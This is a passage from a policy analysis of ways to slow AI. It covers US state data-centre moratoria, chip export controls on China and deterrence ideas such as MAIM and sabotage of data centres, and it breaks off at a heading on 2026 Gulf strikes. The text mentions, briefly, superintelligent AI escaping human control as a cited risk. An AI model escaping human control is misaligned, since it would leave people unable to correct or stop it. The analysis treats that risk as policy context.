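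ERCOT's sorting of projects supports him. In September it conditionally placed 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier, for projects it had studied enough to connect, and 127.9 gigawatts in a second tier, for projects that needed more study. It excluded another 302.2 gigawatts from the current round, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The top tier therefore held only 13 per cent of the total, including the excluded projects. Some of the excluded projects are probably real and will go into a later study, but counting the whole queue as capacity lost to the Texas pause would exaggerate the loss several times over.

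A 2025 Texas law should remove some of the duplicates. It requires applicants to prove they control a site, to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

### The Texas pause

About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is to be built in Texas, according to a CNN figure quoted in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection and said that none could advance until it was complete. The same day, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, stopped its study of large projects and barred data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more from switching on.

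The order did not affect data centres already operating, as Linklaters notes. ERCOT sent questions to projects between 25 and 75 megawatts, but it stopped only larger ones from switching on. Developers could keep building while they waited. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) says the order was "not a moratorium on data center development". A site with its own power plant did not need ERCOT's approval.

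On 21 September Abbott closed part of this gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Gas turbines need air permits, so Texas was now obstructing data centres' access to both grid power and the main alternative to it. Two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through despite this second pause, and the regulator then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November.

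The grid pause was apparently still in force on 28 November, when National Law Review found no notice lifting it. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss the results a week later.

Even a pause of several months may delay many projects only slightly. In August, ERCOT expected the audit to take less than nine months and had not asked to postpone the study results due in April 2027. If it meets that date, the pause will not have delayed projects waiting for the study. The pause mainly affects the few projects that were ready to switch on. Gibson Dunn reports that ERCOT expected six large projects in its August stability assessment, a technical check before connection, and that another 17 might qualify in November.

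A longer pause may follow under Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott on 3 November and takes office on 19 January. She has promised to block all new approvals until the legislature passes rules on electricity, water, tax breaks and local consent. The moratorium's length would depend on the legislature and the extent of her legal powers, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she has said she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. Her moratorium could be short, because a majority of the state senate has already signed a bill with rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks.

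### Other moratoria, and what they are for

By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres (the very large sites that cloud companies use) for up to a year. Legislators had passed a bill covering any site above 20 megawatts, but Hochul issued this narrower order instead of signing it.

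Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban in the spring session. In October, Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls this a de facto moratorium. A Virginia senator proposed a three-year ban the same month.

Almost none of these measures aims to slow AI. Hochul said she wanted time for rules to protect electricity customers, the environment, the grid and local communities. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives similar reasons. Data Center Watch found in its first report that opponents mostly cited utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. But AI itself is a growing concern. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, lists the threat to jobs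 among the reasons more than 70 per cent of Americans oppose data centres in their area.

The clear exception is a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House in June. It would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws protecting the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Sanders cited warnings of mass job losses and of superintelligent AI escaping human control. The bill has little chance of becoming law under President Trump, whose administration treats data centres as a national priority.

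Opponents' motives determine what would end a moratorium. If residents object to higher bills, a developer can offer to pay for the power lines. Meta has agreed to buy 7 gigawatts of power for a site in Louisiana, and the utility claims that the deal will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Trump has suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend". Hinojosa says she doesn't hate data centres and wants communities to be able to bargain over them. A successful bargain would satisfy most opponents and leave AI companies with just as much compute, at a somewhat higher price.

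### Where blocked projects go

Two North Carolina legislators argue that if their state does not build data centres, "it gets built somewhere else", and give Virginia or another country as possible locations. A developer displaced in this way can cross a county line, use another site it already owns, rent space in a finished building or go abroad. Moving within a state may require only a new application, while moving to another country can require new partners, export licences and sources of electricity.

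A developer that is refused a grid connection can also keep its site and generate its own electricity. Latitude Media expected the Texas grid pause to push projects towards private power plants, which was already happening across the country. These plants are quick to arrange but expensive, and a site that relies entirely on them has no backup when a turbine fails. Some developers may therefore start with their own power and apply for a grid connection later.

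There is good evidence that developers can move blocked projects elsewhere, but much less about how often they do. The published counts do not record whether each blocked project is later built at another site. Much of the argument that all blocked projects move comes from people who want them in their own state, and who therefore have a reason to exaggerate how easily developers can move. Moving also gets harder as more states impose restrictions at the same time. Goldman Sachs estimated after the November elections that states likely to restrict data centres held about 45 per cent of planned American capacity.

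### What blocking 10 gigawatts would achieve

Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, puts the total data-centre capacity that developers have announced in New York at 9.8 gigawatts, compared with 36.4 in Virginia and 98.6 in Texas.

Suppose developers worldwide would otherwise open 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in a year, and opponents block 10 gigawatts. Suppose also that the world's compute would have grown 2.6-fold that year, with all the growth in the new sites. The new sites would then have held 62 per cent of the world's compute at the end of the year, so blocking a third of that capacity removes 21 per cent of the total. This loss can be converted into a delay with the formula for a level cut.

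Developers then rebuild half of the blocked capacity elsewhere, a year late, while other construction continues on trend.

| | Compute missing | Delay if methods do not improve | Delay if methods improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first year | 21% | 88 days | 41 days |
| End of second year, half rebuilt | 4% | 15 days | 7 days |
| End of second year, nothing rebuilt | 8% | 31 days | 15 days |

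The delay shrinks even if developers never replace the missing 10 gigawatts, because total capacity grows much larger and the shortfall becomes a smaller share of it. As with withheld chips, opponents could maintain the delay only by blocking a third of new capacity every year.

The weakest assumption is that the world would have opened 30 gigawatts of data centres that year. If it would have opened only 16, Sightline's figure for 2026, the first-year delay would be about six months. But if the blocked projects were as speculative as those in the Texas queue, and only 13 per cent would have opened, the delay would be 11 days. A moratorium on new permits would also take longer to have any effect, because sites already under construction would still open.

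### Frontier training sites

Frontier developers would probably lose less than their share, as in a chip shortage, and their largest sites are also hard to stop.

Work continued at several such sites during the Texas pauses. Oracle told investors in September that it had received six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus, which serves OpenAI, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November. The first data-centre permit after the freeze apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Kern also cites a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without using the grid, and concludes that the Texas projects actually going ahead tend to have a customer and their own power.

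A company spending tens of billions of dollars on chips can afford a private power plant, a new water system and years of litigation if these let it use the chips sooner. Tom's Hardware reported that SpaceXAI ran 59 gas turbines without permits at Colossus 2. A smaller developer would have had more trouble paying for the turbines or defending their use.

Large developers also have political support. Many local officials want the tax revenue from data centres, and the federal government wants the United States to lead in AI. Memphis, where SpaceXAI has some of its largest sites, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium (Building Design+Construction, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

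Data centres that serve users benefit from being near cities, but those that train models can be built wherever their owners find land and power. Very large training sites are harder to place, because few locations can supply a gigawatt quickly and projects of that size attract opponents. Blocking a training site late in construction would therefore hurt its owner much more than rejecting an early proposal.

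To bind frontier developers, a moratorium would have to cover at least the whole country, and preferably the other countries where they could build. It would have to apply to sites with their own power as well as those on the grid, and to extensions and converted warehouses as well as new buildings. Bickerton notes that SpaceXAI has looked at converting warehouses in Texas. The moratorium would also have to count neighbouring buildings together, or a developer could split a large campus into parts that each fell below the threshold.

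Exempting projects that already have approval, as Hinojosa expects to do, would let construction continue for a year or more. Unless the moratorium also restricted new chips in existing buildings, operators could keep replacing old chips with ones that do more work for the same electricity. None of the state measures comes close to this coverage. The Sanders bill covers the whole country, but it is a ban on construction, so existing data centres would stay in use.

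### The case for and against

People who want to slow AI have practical reasons to support construction bans. Data centres are large and fixed in place, and states already have agencies that can refuse them permits. Inspectors can enforce a ban without understanding what a model can do. A ban can also attract people who disagree about AI, since people worried about extinction and people worried about their local water supply can oppose the same data centre. A national ban might persuade other governments that the United States was serious about slowing down, though it might equally encourage them to build more while American companies could not.

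Local supporters mostly argue instead that communities need time and bargaining power. Developers promise jobs, but the numbers are uncertain. Oracle representatives have said the Abilene campus will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100.

Supporters of data centres reply that they benefit the wider economy. A Virginia legislative commission estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's output. But one of the best arguments against construction comes from the same commission, which found that unconstrained demand for power in Virginia would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres, and that building enough infrastructure for even half of the increase would be very difficult.

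IFP worries that if automated AI research caused visible harm, governments that had prepared nothing more precise might rush into a broad ban. It objects that such a ban would take away useful computing power. This objection is strong against a permanent national ban but weaker against a short local moratorium, which would barely affect the total supply of compute and so would do almost nothing to slow AI.

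## Export controls as a test of chip denial

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 in order to hold back AI development there. American states, by contrast, paused data centres mostly for local reasons. The export controls are the largest and longest-running attempt at chip denial.

### Four years of changing rules

The earliest American controls covered chip-making equipment and particular companies, including Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of all chips above certain performance limits, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 too. It lifted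 the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. It was still about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January the Commerce Department began deciding applications case by case. Sellers could ship to China at most half the quantity they shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, among other conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

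By May the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (Engadget, 2026) reports that the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

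Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). About 600,000 H200s were meanwhile in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Most of these cannot be part of the $2.4 billion, because that would mean about $4,000 a chip, which is too low a price for an H200.

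On 20 November, the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Congress may soon make the rules harder to relax. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. One would give Congress a say over chip exports, another would require chip makers to track their chips' locations, and the third would press allied countries to stop selling and servicing advanced chip-making equipment in China.

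### What the controls leave available

The controls deny China the best finished chips, some of the machines for making them, and the services of foreign chip plants. A plant such as TSMC's must presume that the controls cover an advanced processor unless it can show that they don't. In November 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed the ways a plant can show this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls on machines are far from complete, since ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

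Export controls don't remove the chips that Chinese companies already have. These companies can also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled chips or use Chinese-made ones. The table gives the rough size of each source in H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China, to the end of 2025 | about 1.2 million | In use |
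| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Investigations continue |
| Rented from American cloud companies | between 670,000 and 9 million | Larger rentals need a licence |
| H200s held in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Waiting for Chinese permission |

The H200s in Hong Kong amount to nearly as much compute as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. So Chinese policy is now also keeping a lot of compute out of the country, and the export controls cause only part of China's shortage.

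The amount of compute China rents is the most uncertain figure. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then bought large numbers of chips and rented them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to China, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is several times all the compute in China, so it is better read as a ceiling than an estimate.

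On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department acted to restrict the renting of computing power. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, also need a licence unless the buyer is American.

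The rule could matter more than another limit on chip sales, because it affects chips that Chinese developers are already using. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Tencent would benefit from weaker rules, but his remark is consistent with other signs that Chinese developers depended on rented compute.

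### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. Smuggling a small share of the world's supply can therefore make a large difference to the country under restriction.

Specific allegations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that. In the larger case, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

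In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed stopped, and moved to the Justice Department, after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. No court has established that the missing chips went to China. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

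Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, then scaled up the known cases. It based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chips. It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Estimates from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are broadly compatible with these, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work.

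If the central estimate is right, smuggling raised the amount of AI compute inside China by about 55 per cent. At the world's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, that increase equals about five and a half months of hardware growth. If methods also improve threefold a year, the extra compute brings a given capability forward by less than three months. Smuggling has clearly weakened the controls, but it has not come close to cancelling their effect.

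### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips raises it to about 8 per cent, close to the customs-based estimate of roughly 10 per cent.

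ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, higher than the 1.9 million implied by Epoch AI's figures. One analyst estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need, another counted supply, and they compared results only after both had finished. The demand analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and says that both may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

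China's own chips have not made up for those denied by export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1 per cent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

China's main shortage seems to be of high-bandwidth memory rather than processors. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, can supply enough silicon for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026) by the venture-capital firm Wing. Wing estimates that the supply of Chinese-made memory limits output in 2026 to between 250,000 and 300,000 packages of the Ascend 910C class. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that memory will determine how far Huawei falls behind.

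### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, lagged the frontier by about four months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure is a rough guide to China's position. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. It warned against generalising the result to other capabilities.

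These lags are shorter than China's hardware alone would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If compute in both countries grows 2.6-fold a year, China's hardware is about two years behind. Chinese developers with immediate access to every American improvement in methods would have models almost a year behind if methods improve threefold a year, and about seven months behind if they improve tenfold.

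The calculation compares national totals, but a single well-supplied developer can produce a good model. A Chinese company with fewer customers may also be able to spend a larger share of its compute on training. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad shorten the lag further, because they are counted in the total of the country where the data centre is. The Indian Express reports on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The finding supports claims that Chinese developers have used banned hardware, but chips in a rented data centre in Malaysia would presumably leave the same patterns as smuggled ones.

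### Why the lag is not the delay

The delay caused by the controls is the difference between when Chinese developers reach a capability and when they would have reached it without the controls. Nobody can observe the second date, so a lag of four months does not show that the controls delayed China by four months.

Chinese AI companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones even without export controls. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of their owners are large and profitable, though, and could have paid for more chips. China's falling share of the world's compute is also ambiguous evidence of the controls' effect, because American companies were increasing their spending very quickly over the same years.

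Copying, on the other hand, makes the lag understate the effect of the controls. Chinese developers can read American research, try features that have already worked elsewhere and train their models on the outputs of American ones. A developer that is further behind has more to copy, which keeps it from falling much further back. The controls could therefore have prevented a great deal of independent research in China without greatly increasing the lag on benchmarks.

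If China would have had twice as much compute without the controls, they would delay a given capability by about four months, assuming that compute grows 2.6-fold and methods improve threefold each year. That is as long as the entire lag Epoch AI measured. If China would have had only a quarter more compute, the delay would be little more than a month. The available evidence doesn't rule out either assumption about China's compute.

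The rule on renting may provide a better test. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so some Chinese developers could suddenly lose compute around mid-February 2027. If their models then fell further behind while American progress continued at the same pace, that would be good evidence that a shortage of compute was holding them back. But Beijing could spoil the test by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong.

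### Do the controls speed up Chinese chip-making?

Critics argue that the controls will eventually make China less dependent on foreign chips. Huang has said that limiting access to American technology could strengthen Chinese competitors, and called the policy a mistake that is "hard to unwind" (Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*). The Business Times considers this the best argument against tighter controls, because keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Trump made a similar point in November: "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

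Huang was defending his company's sales, but some independent evidence supports his view. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI compute in China. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips now have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's, and Huawei can use the revenue from its sales to fund further development.

Still, Epoch AI attributes Huawei's lead to the pause in Nvidia's official exports. Huawei could take first place in a shrinking market without making more chips than it otherwise would have. If memory limits production, extra demand cannot raise output until Chinese manufacturers can make more memory. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says Chinese chips are probably "many years behind". He was defending his own government's policy, but Epoch AI's production estimates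 support his claim.

Beijing's response to the H20 and H200 is another problem for the critics. When the United States allowed sales, the Chinese government restricted imports and told companies to favour domestic chips, so Huawei remained protected from American competition. But Beijing may have learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the controls did speed up its effort to develop domestic chips, and relaxing them later could not undo that.

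Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Chinese replacements, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory make those replacements harder to produce. So far, the restrictions on equipment and memory seem to have had the larger effect. That could change over ten years if demand shielded from foreign competition pays for a Chinese supply chain that no longer needs foreign machines.

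Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia and still increase its output. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year and Huawei's fell from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 1 per cent in two years, Huawei's output would still grow by about half over that period. The controls may prevent China from catching up even as its compute continues to grow.

### Restricting one country or everyone

China's experience probably understates the effect of the same proportional cut applied to every country. American developers still run experiments on a growing stock of chips, and Chinese developers can use many of the results, so China loses compute while methods keep improving almost as fast as before. A general restriction would leave no unrestricted leader to copy. If better methods depend on large experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, they would arrive more slowly for everyone. Halving the growth of compute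 would then cause about three more years of delay for a milestone five years away. If Barnett is right that many innovations need little compute, losing a leader to copy would matter less.

Smuggling and renting also depend on plentiful chips elsewhere, and both drew on a world supply that was growing very quickly. A worldwide cut in production would leave fewer chips to divert and fewer foreign data centres with spare capacity, although it would also raise the price evaders were willing to pay. A country that refused to join would have an even stronger reason than China has now to build its own chip industry, because it could take the lead rather than just catch up. A general restriction would therefore still need controls on chip-making equipment.

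A general restriction would also face much more political resistance. American officials could present the controls on China as a way to stay ahead, but a general restriction would hold back American companies too. Even the narrower policy changed direction repeatedly between 2022 and 2026, partly under pressure from Nvidia. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China made up only about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, so it would have far more reason to fight a general restriction.

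## Threats and force against data centres and chip plants

Export controls, taxes and construction bans all leave a rival's existing chips running. A government that feared a foreign AI project might instead threaten to disable the project's data centres, or attack them. Most of the debate about this is theoretical, but in 2026 Iranian drones damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf. Although Iran was not trying to slow AI, the aftermath provides some evidence of how long such damage lasts and whether it deters investors.

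### Gwern on chip plants

The idea of slowing AI by acting on chip plants predates the current boom. Around 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that states could hold back computing because so much of it depends on a few factories. Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Gwern was mainly interested in whole brain emulation, a proposal to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, which would need enormous computing power. Slower hardware would make it more likely that someone would write an AI from scratch before anyone could emulate a brain.

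Fewer than 14 companies then made most of the world's chips. Twenty could make an older generation, but only five the most advanced one. The price of a new plant had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was planning one for over $26 billion. Gwern did not expect manufacturers to escape a restriction by switching to many small plants, because chips get cheaper as a plant makes more of them. Small plants would raise prices and slow progress anyway.

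Gwern thought that a state or a coalition of states could regulate chip plants or, in the extreme, attack them, while small groups could not achieve much. He also predicted, with "~100% confidence", that no military would ever attack chip plants to delay AI. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union to stop it getting nuclear weapons, even though that danger was much clearer. He took some encouragement from the limited spread of nuclear weapons since then. Most people had expected many countries to get them, but 67 years after Hiroshima he counted only eight that had.

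Chip production is even more concentrated than it was in 2012, and new plants still take years to open. Gwern worried that the opportunity would close once China caught up, perhaps around 2031, but Chinese AI chips remain far behind. A bigger change is that frontier AI turned out to need huge amounts of hardware, so slower chip production would now delay it directly, though only gradually.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

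In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that threats against AI projects could work somewhat like nuclear deterrence. Their concern was superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argued that a state that rushed to build it might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project first, by covertly degrading its training runs or physically damaging its infrastructure. If every state expected this response, none would dare make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

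The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but a state that ignores a MAIM threat expects to lose an AI project, not its cities as it would after starting a nuclear war. A rival is more likely to believe this milder threat, but it also has less to fear and might take the chance.

According to MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence would require a clear red line that rivals can monitor and a state that is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must also be large enough to matter to a government that responds predictably to incentives.

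Monitoring is difficult because a rival can see a large data centre from a satellite but not what its chips are computing. Better AI methods may also leave no visible trace. A state that relied on sabotage would have to detect a dangerous project early enough to act, without mistaking ordinary commercial work for one.

The red line also has to come early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests forbidding the training of a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability, but a developer may learn that its model has crossed such a line only by testing it after training. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption of the theory, which is that rivals can observe and interrupt some level of progress, and that interrupting it would prevent the development of smarter systems. If AI improves in many small steps, a state could keep advancing without ever giving its rivals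 an obvious moment to act.

It is also hard to make the threat credible while limiting the violence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls destroying data centres a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and notes that past sabotage has typically occurred in wartime. A government might doubt that its nuclear-armed rival would risk a war over a suspicious training run. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better defences could make the situation more dangerous. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

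Finally, the damage must last, but developers can keep copies of a trained model elsewhere, buy new chips and rebuild. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence could slow the most advanced projects for a while but is unlikely to stop AI permanently. It still considers deterrence a promising strategy because mutual threats would slow both sides, whereas in an ordinary race each side tries to slow only its rival.

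### Can MAIM survive its critics?

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the idea that rival states could safely hold each other back in this way. The nuclear parallel is weak on the point MAIM most depends on, because a missile launch is unmistakable and calls for an immediate decision, while an AI project can advance for months and look like normal business.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of these problems. They suggested that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build AI infrastructure far from cities, and make data centres more transparent to rivals. These measures would help, but most require states to cooperate. Two governments willing to open their data centres to each other might be close to agreeing on limits directly, which would reduce their need for sabotage.

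*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It argues that powerful states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and that stabilising measures make that temptation less dangerous. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* also treats MAIM partly as a forecast that countries will use cyberattacks or even military strikes to stop a rival's race to superintelligence.

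The forecast is less certain than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. In Gwern's example of the early Cold War, a superpower remained passive while its rival developed a weapon that threatened its survival. Leaders may also disagree about whether superintelligence is near, and a government that does not believe in the danger won't start a war to prevent it. Even if states would attempt sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja predict, the result might not be stable. The risk of sabotage would then be a good reason to establish red lines and emergency communications before a crisis.

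### Enforcing a treaty by force

Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, instead called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development in TIME magazine in 2023, and wanted governments to enforce it even against countries that had not signed. MIRI quotes him as saying that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing a last resort for states responding to a violation of an international agreement, and was not calling for attacks by private individuals.

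Yudkowsky accepted that this could mean war, and wrote that governments should fear a shooting conflict between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. His view follows if one expects, as he does, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at a few per cent, or who thinks a single illegal data centre would add little to it, could reasonably think war is worse.

A treaty would help define the red line, because members would agree on what was forbidden before anyone made a threat. It might also make enforcement seem more legitimate to other countries. But it would do little to reduce the danger of attacking a nuclear-armed country that refused to join. Threats of force would be most credible against smaller states, and the proposal would depend on the major powers restraining themselves.

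### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, proposed in mid-2026 that an agreement include the loss of compute from the start. Its plan for an international slowdown would let the United States and China keep building data centres, because governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms. The extra compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. But if the agreement collapsed, both sides could use that compute to race each other in AI development.

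The project therefore suggests placing new American data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, beside the United States. Neither country could defend its own sites if the agreement failed, so each would destroy its own chips before the other could take them. Both would then rely on small agreed reserves, sized in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It warns that if the sites were further from the opposing country, the two sides might fight over them, or one might keep its chips.

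This arrangement has an advantage over MAIM because each side destroys its own property, so nobody has to bomb anything. But it depends on both sides trusting that the chips would be destroyed in time, even if one side attacked without warning. A false alarm could also lead a government to destroy hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars while the agreement was still working. Canada and Mongolia would have to accept the arrangement too, and each might have its own reasons to keep the chips intact.

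The losses would also be less equal than they look, because destroying the data centres would leave the chip plants intact, and the United States and its allies could replace their chips much faster than China could. The American government might therefore see the collapse of the deal as an opportunity, unless the deal also restricted new chip production. Chips already installed at home are a smaller problem, because at recent growth rates most compute would be in the new sites within two years. A slower build-out would leave a larger share at home.

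The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. That is a good reason to plan for how a deal might end. The risk of a breakdown would also make companies reluctant to put their best hardware where they had a substantial chance of losing it.

### The Gulf strikes of 2026

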